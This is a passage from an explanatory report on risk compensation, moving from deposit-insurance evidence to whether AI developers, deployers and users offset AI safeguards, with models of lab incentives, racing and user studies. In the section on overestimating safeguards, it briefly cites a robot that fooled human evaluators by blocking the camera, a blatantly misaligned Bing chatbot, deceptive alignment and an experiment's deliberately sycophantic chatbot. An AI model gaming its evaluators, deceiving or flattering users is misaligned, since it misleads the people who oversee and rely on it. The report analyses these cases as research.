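| More than 12% of the country's banking assets | No clear change |

Holders of a bank's subordinated debt are repaid only after its other creditors if it fails, so they have a strong reason to monitor the bank. The deposit insurance schemes did not cover them. Gropp and Vesala conclude that European creditors had previously expected the government to protect almost everyone, and that some learned from the schemes' written limits that they would not be protected.

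Gropp and Vesala did not ask creditors what they expected, so their conclusion about creditors' expectations is an inference from how the banks behaved. Banking crises in Sweden and Finland in the early 1990s may also explain some of the higher risk without explicit insurance. They repeated the analysis with only the four late adopters, but this left 56 observations and kept both crisis countries in the sample. The differences between types of bank are better evidence, because a general recovery would not obviously favour banks with more subordinated debt.

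### How both results can hold

Gropp and Vesala model when explicit insurance should help. A bank can make failure less likely by putting effort into checking its borrowers. It has more reason to do so when its creditors have more to lose, because they will then charge a careful bank less interest.

Let *a* be the share of the bank's funding that comes from deposits. Under an implicit guarantee, suppose creditors think the government would repay depositors with probability *D* and other lenders with probability *B*. The share of funding they regard as at risk is *a*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *B*). Explicit insurance that fully covers deposits and credibly excludes everyone else leaves 1 − *a* at risk. This is the larger share, and the bank is therefore more careful, when

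*a* < *B* / (1 − *D* + *B*)

If creditors had expected the same chance of rescue for everybody, the condition is that *a* is smaller than that chance. The table uses invented numbers for a bank that gets 60 percent of its funding from deposits.

| Guarantee | Share of funding creditors regard as at risk |
|---|---|
| Implicit, with an 80% chance of rescue for everyone | 20% |
| Implicit, with a 30% chance of rescue for everyone | 70% |
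| Explicit for deposits, with no rescue for the rest | 40% |
| Explicit for deposits, with a 50% chance of rescue for the rest | 20% |

Introducing credible insurance makes the bank safer if people had thought a rescue was 80 percent likely, and riskier if they had thought it was 30 percent likely. As in the earlier example, disclosure helps when people had assumed more protection than the announcement gives them. But if creditors think there is a 50 percent chance that the government will rescue the uninsured too, the bank is no more careful than it was under the generous implicit guarantee.

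Gropp and Vesala suggest that credibility explains much of their disagreement with earlier research, which relied heavily on data from developing countries and from the United States in the 1920s. In a country with weak courts and no clear procedure for closing a bank, people may not believe that the limit will hold. Such a country may also have few uninsured lenders able to monitor its banks. Gropp and Vesala accept that constructive ambiguity could work better there. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt likewise report that the link between explicit insurance and crises was not significant where institutions were strong.

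Coverage may also explain some of the difference. The Central African Republic and Chad adopted limits of 13 to 15 times income per person, far above the level at which most depositors would still have a reason to watch their bank. But Gropp and Vesala found no effect of unusually high coverage within Europe.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A bank can take more risk without causing a national crisis, and insurance can prevent runs while encouraging bad lending. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that generous safety nets were associated with riskier banks in normal years and safer banks during the global financial crisis. Over the whole period they studied, the harm outweighed the benefit.

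None of this evidence isolates the effect of an announcement, because an explicit deposit insurance scheme also gives depositors a legal right they did not have before. It changes their actual protection as well as their beliefs.

### Later evidence

Most of the later studies in Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt's review find that banks respond to changes in explicit guarantees. After Bolivia adopted deposit insurance, its banks were more likely to make risky loans, and they did not have to pay higher interest rates themselves for the added risk. When the United States raised its deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008, the banks that gained the most insured deposits put more money into risky commercial property loans. When German savings banks lost their government guarantees after a lawsuit in 2001, they cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers. But a 2022 study by Charles Calomiris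 and Sophia Chen found no conclusive evidence that more generous insurance makes crises more frequent or severe.

Banks may also respond by taking fewer precautions. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) reports that banks' capital, which absorbs losses, fell by about 15 percent relative to their assets after countries adopted explicit insurance. In a theoretical model in *Liquidity, Risk-Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort* (Repullo, 2005), a bank that can get emergency loans without penalty makes investments just as risky as it would without that access but keeps less money in reserve, so a study of its investments alone would miss the response.

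The 2013 study differs from Gropp and Vesala's on whether explicit insurance makes the typical bank riskier, but both found that the largest banks hardly responded. This would be expected if large banks already assumed that the government would save them. They would learn nothing new about their own protection from an announcement of deposit insurance, and keeping it quiet would not have made them more careful. Large banks also differ in other ways, such as how closely regulators supervise them, so the pattern is only suggestive.

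People sometimes believe a published limit. When Denmark restricted its deposit insurance, deposits above the new limit fell by half. People can also doubt a full guarantee. In 1987, riskier American savings and loan associations had to pay more interest even on fully insured deposits, because the fund that insured them was insolvent.

Silicon Valley Bank failed within two days in March 2023. Most of its customers were businesses with more than the $250,000 that the American government insures, but the authorities repaid every customer in full, and did the same at Signature Bank. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt argue that this strengthened expectations of government support and will encourage banks to take bigger risks with large depositors' money. The official limit is still $250,000, but a company choosing a bank now has reason to expect the government to cover deposits above it.

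## Whether AI developers offset their own safeguards

An AI developer mostly builds and tests its own safeguards, whereas a bank relies on a government guarantee. The developer then decides how capable a model to release and who may use it. If it releases a more dangerous model because its safeguards have improved, it offsets some of its own safety work. Hiding the safeguards from users doesn't prevent this, because the developer still knows about them. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of offset, so the argument has to start from theory.

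### Trammell's model

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, imagines a single AI lab whose system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work *S*. The lab then chooses a level of capability *C*, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The chance of survival is

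e^(−*C*/*S*)

so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the lab's utility is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better the lab considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. Utility rises in a straight line because Trammell measures capability by the utility it brings. The lab therefore wants to maximise

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The derivative of this with respect to *C* is e^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*]. It is positive as long as *C* + *k* is less than *S* and negative after that, so the lab does best at

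*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no larger than *k*, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. Otherwise the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive. The table shows the effect of doubling safety work from 2 to 4 when *k* = 1.

| Actual *S* | *S* the lab believes in | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Lab's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
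| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

If the lab knows about the extra safety work, it triples its capability and survival becomes less likely than before, which is an *f* of about −1.8 on Evans's scale. If it still believes that *S* is 2, it doesn't change its capability and the safety work has its full effect.

The lab more than offsets the safety work because it wants *C* + *k* to equal *S*. When *S* doubles, *C* + *k* must double too, so *C* must more than double if *k* is fixed and positive. With *k* = 0, *C* exactly doubles, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work makes survival more likely only if the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe (a negative *k*).

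Like Peltzman, Trammell relies on price theory. Safety work lets the lab have more capability at the same risk, much as a lower price lets a buyer have more of a good for the same money. Peltzman's theory did not determine the size of the response, but Trammell's choice of survival function does. But the result does not depend on that exact function. If the chance of survival is instead 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is 0, that chance stays at two thirds whatever the value of *S*.

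The lab's expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so its choice is reasonable by its own standards. The extra risk is a problem for people who care more about survival than the lab does. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that labs and safety researchers differ much in how they value survival, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risks are. Trammell replied that people who work on capabilities probably care less, on average, about the distant future.

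If outsiders do more safety work, the lab may also respond by doing less of its own. Trammell calls this crowding out and excludes it from the model by assuming that the lab does no safety work.

### Not knowing about a safeguard and underestimating it

Given the effect of beliefs, Trammell advises people who want to maximise the chance of survival to prefer, other things equal, safety work that seems to reduce risk by less than it really does. The extreme version would be to do the work in secret. He doubts this is usually possible, because a new way to make AI safer has no effect until a lab learns about it and applies it.

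Most of the safeguards in a lab's models can't be hidden from the lab, because the lab builds them. But some protections work without the lab's help. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) mentions "hardening" society against misuse, for example by fixing weaknesses in software. A hospital that fixes its computers becomes harder to attack whether or not the lab knows about it.

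A lab can still underestimate a safeguard it knows about and uses. In the example, a lab that recognised half of the improvement would believe *S* was 3 and choose a capability of 2. The chance of survival would then be 0.61, the same as before the extra safety work. Survival becomes more likely only if the lab misses more than half of the improvement.

The offset depends on how much the lab thinks *S* has changed, not on whether the lab is generally pessimistic. Suppose a lab always believes that *S* is half its true value. When *S* is 2, it believes *S* is 1 and deploys nothing. When *S* rises to 4, it believes *S* is 2 and chooses a capability of 1, so the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.78. This lab is safer at both values of *S* than one with accurate beliefs, but it still responds to the improvement by taking more risk.

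Deliberately keeping a lab's estimate of a safeguard's effectiveness too low would be awkward. The people who build the safeguard usually know the most about how well it works, so they would have to mislead the executives who decide on releases. The executives might then drop the safeguard because it seemed too weak to be worth keeping.

A lab can get some of the same benefit honestly by planning for the cautious end of its estimate. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A lab that plans for 0.3 percent will usually have a better safeguard than it assumes, if real attackers are no more skilled than its testers.

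Overestimating a safeguard may be the more common problem. Guest and colleagues describe how work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, can give a false sense of security. In one case, researchers used feedback from human evaluators to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the evaluators thought it was holding the object. Developers can similarly believe they have blocked misuse when users have not yet found a way around the safeguard. They may also do work meant to look like safety, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing.

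Secrecy does not help when a lab overestimates *S*. If the lab thinks *S* is 5 when it is 4, it chooses a capability of 4 and the chance of survival is 0.37, compared with 0.47 if it knew the truth. A reader of Trammell's post suggested publicising how little a safety measure has achieved whenever people overestimate it. This follows the same logic as Trammell's advice but requires more disclosure instead of less.

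A safeguard can also hide evidence of future risks. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use existing alignment techniques to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot's behaviour made more people aware of the problem and caused little harm. The techniques might have fixed that chatbot but failed on more capable successors, and society could have concluded that alignment was easy. Similarly, in Summala's account of driving, a skid that frightens a driver without hurting anyone can prevent a worse one. But the argument only works while failures do little harm, and the people harmed did not choose to be harmed so that others would be warned.

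### Capped benefits and delays

Trammell's model exaggerates the offset if capability can bring only so much benefit. Suppose the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 3. With *k* = 1, it reaches that limit when *S* is 4, and from then on safety work has its full effect:

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
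| 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.78 |

Trammell finds the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for many people to use, further improvements made each flight much safer. Flying more recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money, so airlines had little reason to offset these improvements by taking more risks. He adds that a real limit would be less abrupt than the one in the table, and that safety would probably always limit capability at least slightly.

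How much secrecy could help also depends on the cap. If the most useful level of capability were 1, the lab would stay at that level when *S* rose from 2 to 4, and the chance of survival would then be 0.78 whether or not the lab knew about the increase.

Delay also weakens the offset. A lab may need months to build a more capable system, and until then the safeguard protects people from the lab's current one. This is a reason to prefer safety measures that labs cannot quickly turn into extra capability. The delay also makes the offset hard to observe. A researcher who sees no change in labs' behavior in the month after publishing a safety method has learned little about what labs will do with it in two years.

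The type of safety work also matters. Trammell recommends work that improves the safety of moderately capable systems, which labs would deploy anyway, more than that of the more capable systems labs are holding back out of caution. Such work gives a lab less reason to move on to the more dangerous system. He notes that there are still good reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, if they currently get less safety work, adding more is less likely to displace other people's efforts.

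### Whether developers are holding back

Another commenter on Trammell's post objected that developers can offset a safeguard only if safety concerns were already holding them back. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them go faster. The commenter saw little restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be much. Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but expected restraint to increase as AI became more powerful and more dangerous.

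Developers have since made several decisions that look like restraint. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons such as biological ones. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model to run more safety tests, then released it a few weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software weaknesses. Later that year Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that were absent from Mythos 5, which remained restricted.

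A delay of a few weeks suggests that safety had only a small effect on the timing. The restricted models are better evidence, because a company gives up potential customers when it keeps a model from the public. But a shortage of computing power could also lead it to restrict access, and outsiders cannot see what it would have done without safety concerns.

Restraint in research is harder to find. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon expressed support. They would have had little reason to call for a slower pace if they had already slowed down. At the end of September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord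 on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

Trammell's *C* combines how capable a system is with how widely a lab deploys it, but the evidence suggests treating the two separately. Developers hold back some releases, so a better safeguard can lead to a wider release now. They seem to hold back their research much less, so there is less reason to think a safeguard would speed up research.

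### Safeguards as a condition of release

The release of Fable 5 may look like risk compensation, since safeguards allowed Anthropic to give the public a model it might otherwise have restricted. Hiding one of those safeguards from users could not have prevented this kind of offset, because Anthropic knew about it when it decided on the release.

Evans's equation does not work well here. If the developer would otherwise have kept the model from the public, a safeguard for public users would have had nothing to make safer, so the expected safety change is zero. Multiplying zero by (1 + *f*) always gives zero, so the equation cannot describe any increase in risk after the release.

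It is more useful to compare the total risk with and without the release. Suppose a restricted model creates 2 units of risk a year and other sources create 20. A public version has 50 times as much use, and its safeguards remove 99 percent of the risk from each use. It adds

2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 unit

compared with 100 units if it had no safeguards. The total rises from 22 to 23 if nothing else changes. But the public version may also reduce other risks, for example because programmers use it to fix software before attackers find the flaws, or because it replaces an older model with weaker protection. If it cuts the other 20 units by more than 5 percent, the total falls.

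The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to how well the safeguards work. If they removed only 90 percent of the risk from each use, the release would add 10 units, and the other risks would have to fall by half to offset this. Developers who rely on a safeguard to justify a release therefore need an accurate estimate of its effect. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, partly because auditors have less to gain than developers from finding a system safe. They also advise developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a release, which is easier if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

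The release also has benefits. People accept the risk of flying because they want to travel, and the public may reasonably accept some risk from an AI model because it is useful. Trammell's model includes this benefit in the lab's utility. If a safety calculation left it out, the best choice would always be to release nothing.

### The dangerous valley

Better alignment can make things worse if it makes a very unsafe AI system safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but still too dangerous for society. Guest and colleagues call this middle range the dangerous valley. When a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will not deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. When it is very safe, deployment is good for nearly everyone.

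Suppose the developer gains 10 from deployment and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, while society as a whole gains 30 and loses 3,000. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, the developer's expected net gain is 10 − 100*q* and society's is 30 − 3,000*q*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's result if it deploys | Society's result if it deploys | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2 | −330 | Holds back |
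| 5% | +5 | −120 | Deploys |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | +15 | Deploys |

The valley is the range of risk between 1 and 10 percent, where deployment has an expected gain for the developer but an expected loss for society. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 12 to 5 percent leaves society 120 units worse off, because the developer would not have deployed without it.

The cause is an externality, a harm to people who have no part in the decision. The lab Trammell describes can reduce the chance of survival even without an externality, because it is itself willing to trade survival for capability. An externality makes the problem worse because the developer ignores most of the harm.

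Guest and colleagues assume that the developer estimates the risk fairly accurately, though they note that it could also enter the valley by mistake. Telling the developer the truth would correct a mistake but would not remove the externality. Hiding the safeguard would stop a developer that still believed the risk was 12 percent from entering the valley. But the same false belief would also stop it from deploying a system with a true risk of 0.5 percent, and society would lose the 15 units it could have gained.

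Guest and colleagues prefer to change what developers are allowed to do or stand to gain, an approach that doesn't depend on anyone misjudging how well a safeguard works. A regulator could require a licence and refuse one for any system in the valley. Developers could agree in advance to share extremely large profits, which would make a risky deployment less attractive. Governments could also limit who has the computing power to build such systems, since a single reckless developer could deploy one.

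### Competition between developers

Competition can make an offset larger, because a developer that gains a little capability may win much of the market. Trammell compares this with NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where studies have found unusually strong risk compensation. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, while an ordinary driver saves only a few minutes.

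Safety researchers have worried that their own work could have this effect. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on methods for understanding and controlling AI systems, includes a checklist of ways the research might do harm. One is that people might become less concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that developers or countries might race harder as a result.

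In a race to develop a risky technology, a competitor may spend less on safety and more on performance to improve its chance of finishing first, since others bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled a race in which competitors can wait and learn more before using the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety.

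*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a related model of subsidies for developers. In this model, subsidising the more careful of two competitors is typically better if the other sees almost no risk of disaster, but subsidising the other can be better if it is only moderately less concerned. The effect of a safety measure therefore depends on who receives it and what their rivals believe.

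Gan's model illustrates how much competition might matter. Three labs each bear only part of the danger their speed creates, and the one that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all of them would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Most of the inputs are assumptions or come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

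Safety work reduces risk in this scenario rather than backfiring. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to 54 percent, which is still far worse than under the common rule. The result fits the commenter's point about restraint, since labs that are already racing have less caution left to abandon.

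Fudenberg and Koh find that different kinds of safety progress can have opposite effects on developers' behavior. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. A firm that exceeds this level exposes both to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can either race or keep pace with the safe level.

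The outcome depends on the hazard above the safe level and on *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. If the hazard is constant above the safe level, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both possible outcomes.
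- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs give these results:

| | Slow safety progress (*g* = 0.5) | Fast safety progress (*g* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard of 0.6** | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| **Hazard of 0.3** | Racing | Pacing |

When safety progress is slow, a safeguard that makes it less dangerous to exceed the safe level can lead firms to race. Research that raises the safe level faster has the opposite effect, because firms give up less growth by waiting for that level to rise.

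Hiding a safeguard that lowers the hazard might help keep firms cautious, but hiding rapid progress in raising the safe level could do harm, since a firm that thinks safety is advancing slowly has less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see the safe level, so they do not test either possibility.

They do study hidden capabilities. A firm that develops AI in private can build a lead before its rival notices, so a longer delay between development and deployment makes a safe pace harder to sustain. They suggest that outside evaluators could help by revealing internal progress earlier.

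### Hiding a safeguard from rivals

A developer can keep a safety method from its rivals more easily than from itself. Whether this makes the rivals safer depends on how they would respond to having it. Trammell's model, with *k* = 1 and a method that raises *S* from 2 to 4, gives two very different answers:

| Rival's behaviour | Chance of survival without the method | Chance of survival with the method |
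|---|---|---|
| Chooses capability according to its safeguards | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Races to a capability of 3 whatever its safeguards | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Keeping a safeguard method secret slows a rival developer only if the rival is holding back because it lacks the method. Otherwise, the rival continues without the protection. Development has been fast despite calls for a slower pace, which suggests that secrecy is more likely to leave a rival's research unprotected than to slow it, though a missing safeguard might still delay a particular release.

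Secrecy could also make a restrained rival less careful. A developer with a private safety method can release a model sooner, and its rivals may see the release but not the safeguard that made it possible. They might conclude that the developer has abandoned caution and start racing too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a safe pace by each threatening to race permanently if the other speeds up, so such a misunderstanding could end their restraint for good.

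Falling behind may encourage risk taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A simplified experiment cannot show how a company would behave, but it gives some reason to doubt that a developer makes its rivals safer by withholding a method that lets the developer move ahead.

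A developer also has some choice about which details of a safeguard to hide. If it announces a powerful safeguard but keeps the method secret, rivals learn that a safe release is possible but not how to achieve one. This could encourage them to look for their own method, or to release a model with a poor imitation of the safeguard. Sharing the method and its known weaknesses lets rivals use the safeguard and makes it harder for them to overestimate it.

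Guest and colleagues suggest a narrower form of secrecy, in which some safety findings that could also help people build more dangerous systems are shared only with people working on safeguards for powerful AI, perhaps through government safety institutes or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. They warn that this makes it harder for other researchers to check the findings and build on them, and think it will often be the wrong choice. Restricting the findings in this way also does little to stop developers from offsetting the safeguards, because the people who most need the findings work for the companies that decide what to release.

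## Whether deployers, users and regulators offset AI safeguards

Most people who could respond to an AI safeguard did not build it. A deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or process, knows what the developer tells it and what it learns from testing. The person using the product usually knows less, and regulators and voters often know only what is announced publicly. Any of them could take more risk because a model seems safer, but they would do so in different ways, and some of the risk would fall on other people.

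| | What they can perceive | Extra risk they could take | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Refusals, labels, how well the model has served them so far | Checking answers less, sharing more private information | Usually themselves |
| **Deployers** | The developer's documents, their own tests, failures in use | Giving the model more access and less supervision | Customers and outsiders, and the deployer if it is liable |
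| **Regulators and voters** | Announcements, published reports, incidents in the news | Weaker rules, fewer inspections | The public |

The ideal experiment on users would give everyone the same chatbot with the same guardrails (filters and refusals that block harmful output) and tell only half of them about the guardrails. None of the experiments below uses exactly this design. Some test the effect of telling people that a system is certified, others test warnings about a system's faults, and others study privacy on ordinary websites.

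### Certified and verified advisers

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came closest to testing a safety label. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German testing agency, had certified the AI, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would work correctly. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

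| Adviser | Mean amount entrusted | Median | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant, but a moderate effect is still possible. Given how widely the answers varied, the true effect of verification on the mean could be anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. The money was also imaginary, and the labels were unusually candid. For example, the description of the certified adviser included a warning that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, which an advertisement would probably leave out.

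Participants thought they understood the verified adviser better, but learning later in the experiment whether the investment had made or lost money was what substantially changed their trust. If chatbot users are similar, a run of good answers, which a developer can't hide, may make them feel safer than any certificate does.

### Warnings and checking

Warnings test the same link from the other direction. If people adjust their behaviour to how safe they feel, telling them that a chatbot is unreliable should make them more careful. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. The rest saw a banner throughout the conversation, which told them one of the following:

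- The chatbot was AI, not human.
- It might also agree with them when they were wrong.
- Such agreement had also been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. Their data could not rule out slightly larger effects on how right people felt, so the warnings may have helped a little.

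Warning people about flattery lowered their trust but hardly changed their behaviour. This weakens the first premise of the argument for hiding safeguards, that people respond to the safety they perceive. If losing trust has so little effect, gaining trust from an announced safeguard might have little effect too, and secrecy would then preserve very little safety. But this inference is unsafe, because people may find it easier to relax when reassured than to resist flattery when warned.

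It also means that surveys of trust measure the offset poorly. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people handle false information from AI systems. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often conflate. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured doubt directly. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For instance, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

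More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more errors, across three tasks, after reading where the AI system tended to fail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how uncertain a language model was. With one display, people clicked on links to check 20 percent of the wrong answers and 12 percent of the right ones. With another, they reported searching the internet for 51 percent of the wrong answers and 40 percent of the right ones. People who saw no uncertainty information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. This kind of disclosure shows users where they are less protected, which gives them a reason to be more careful there.

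The clearest sign of an offset comes from a study of aids for checking AI-generated answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave participants one of three aids for judging whether an answer was correct: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. Participants with the retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. Those with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. A second AI that checks the first is a safeguard, and people here seem to have let it replace their own checking. Hiding the explanation would not solve this, because it can only help people who read it. Offering the retrieved passages instead is a better remedy.

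*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a separate AI model to check each chatbot response for problems such as overconfidence or flattery. In a two-week study of 45 frequent users, nearly all reported becoming more aware of the risks of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. Such a small study could easily miss a modest change. The extension also displays a message when it finds no problems, and some users might take that as a sign that the answer is right. To find out, researchers could show the message to a random half of users and compare how often each half checked answers containing errors the extension had missed.

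### Privacy assurances

People who feel their data is safe may share more of it. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein explicitly compare such people to Peltzman's drivers. They argue that people focus on whether they control the release of information and forget that they don't control what others do with it afterwards.

In their first experiment, 132 students filled in a survey for what they thought was a new campus networking site. The researchers told some that the site would publish a profile based on their answers, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half of the profiles. The second group faced half the risk but had less control, and they answered 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first group.

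If the students had ignored the change, halving the chance of publication would have cut the share of intrusive questions with a published answer from 81 to 40 percent. The share fell to 31 percent, which gives an *f* of about 0.24 in Evans's equation. Oddly, the students became more careful when they were better protected, because the protection felt like a loss of control. They held back mainly on the intrusive questions, and their answers to open-ended questions about their courses were no shorter, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that some saw less point in answering questions that nobody might read.

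In another of the experiments, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. One group read that the researchers would publish their answers. Other groups could tick a box to permit publication, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. The boxes gave students slightly more protection, because they could answer without being published. But students with boxes allowed the researchers to publish more, especially when each question had its own box. Every student who was asked for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth gave it, although these details make people much easier to identify. Measured by how much became public, the extra control left students less protected, which puts *f* below −1. Brandimarte and colleagues add that no objective standard shows whether the students revealed too much.

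Whether feeling safe was the reason is less clear. Students with more control reported less concern about privacy, but accounting for that concern shrank the effect of the boxes by only 12 to 25 percent. The general link between concern and disclosure is also in doubt. When Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of social networks, most of the findings held up, but people more concerned about privacy disclosed more, not less.

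Explicit assurances have produced conflicting results:

- **More disclosure.** HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, summarises an experiment that paid students in Singapore dollars for personal details without telling them it was a study. A privacy statement raised the predicted chance of disclosure from 90 to 97 percent. Privacy seals had a smaller effect.
- **Less disclosure after a warning.** Schneier, in *Privacy Salience and Social Networking Sites*, describes an experiment in which some people first had to sign a consent warning. An assurance of confidentiality then made them less willing to reveal personal information.
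- **Less disclosure after good news.** Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017), in *Now that you mention it*, had 508 people read a news extract before answering personal questions. Those who read that Dropbox and Microsoft were protecting customers' data gave away less identifying information than those who read about the health benefits of wearable devices. Bad news about Facebook had a similar effect.

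Marreiros and colleagues suggest that people don't worry about privacy until something brings it to mind, and that even good news can do this. A setting also seems able to keep such worries out of mind. John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) report in *Strangers on a Plane* that people can reveal more in a survey that looks frivolous than in one that looks official, although the frivolous one may be riskier.

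Salience doesn't explain everything, since the privacy statement in the Singapore experiment also mentioned privacy, yet students disclosed more. But the increase was small. The students were still better protected overall if the practices behind the statement cut the chance of misuse by more than about 7 percent, which a good safeguard might do.

Applying this to chatbots relies on analogy. A button that deletes old conversations gives users control over the release of their information, much like the tick boxes, and might encourage them to type things they would otherwise keep to themselves. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent considered their conversations sensitive. Earlier research cited there found that people often share sensitive information anyway, sometimes because they misunderstand how the company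 handles it. If they wrongly think the company deletes everything, an accurate statement of what it keeps should make them more careful.

Some privacy safeguards also need the user's help. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that stopped each message before it was sent, highlighted sensitive details and offered ways to protect them. The panel encouraged people to take protective steps, which they could not have done if it had been hidden.

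### Search engines that screen for illness

Users who know that a search engine screens them for illness might put off seeing a doctor. Nobody has measured this response. According to *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, it is most likely if people sign up for a dedicated service that promises to alert them.

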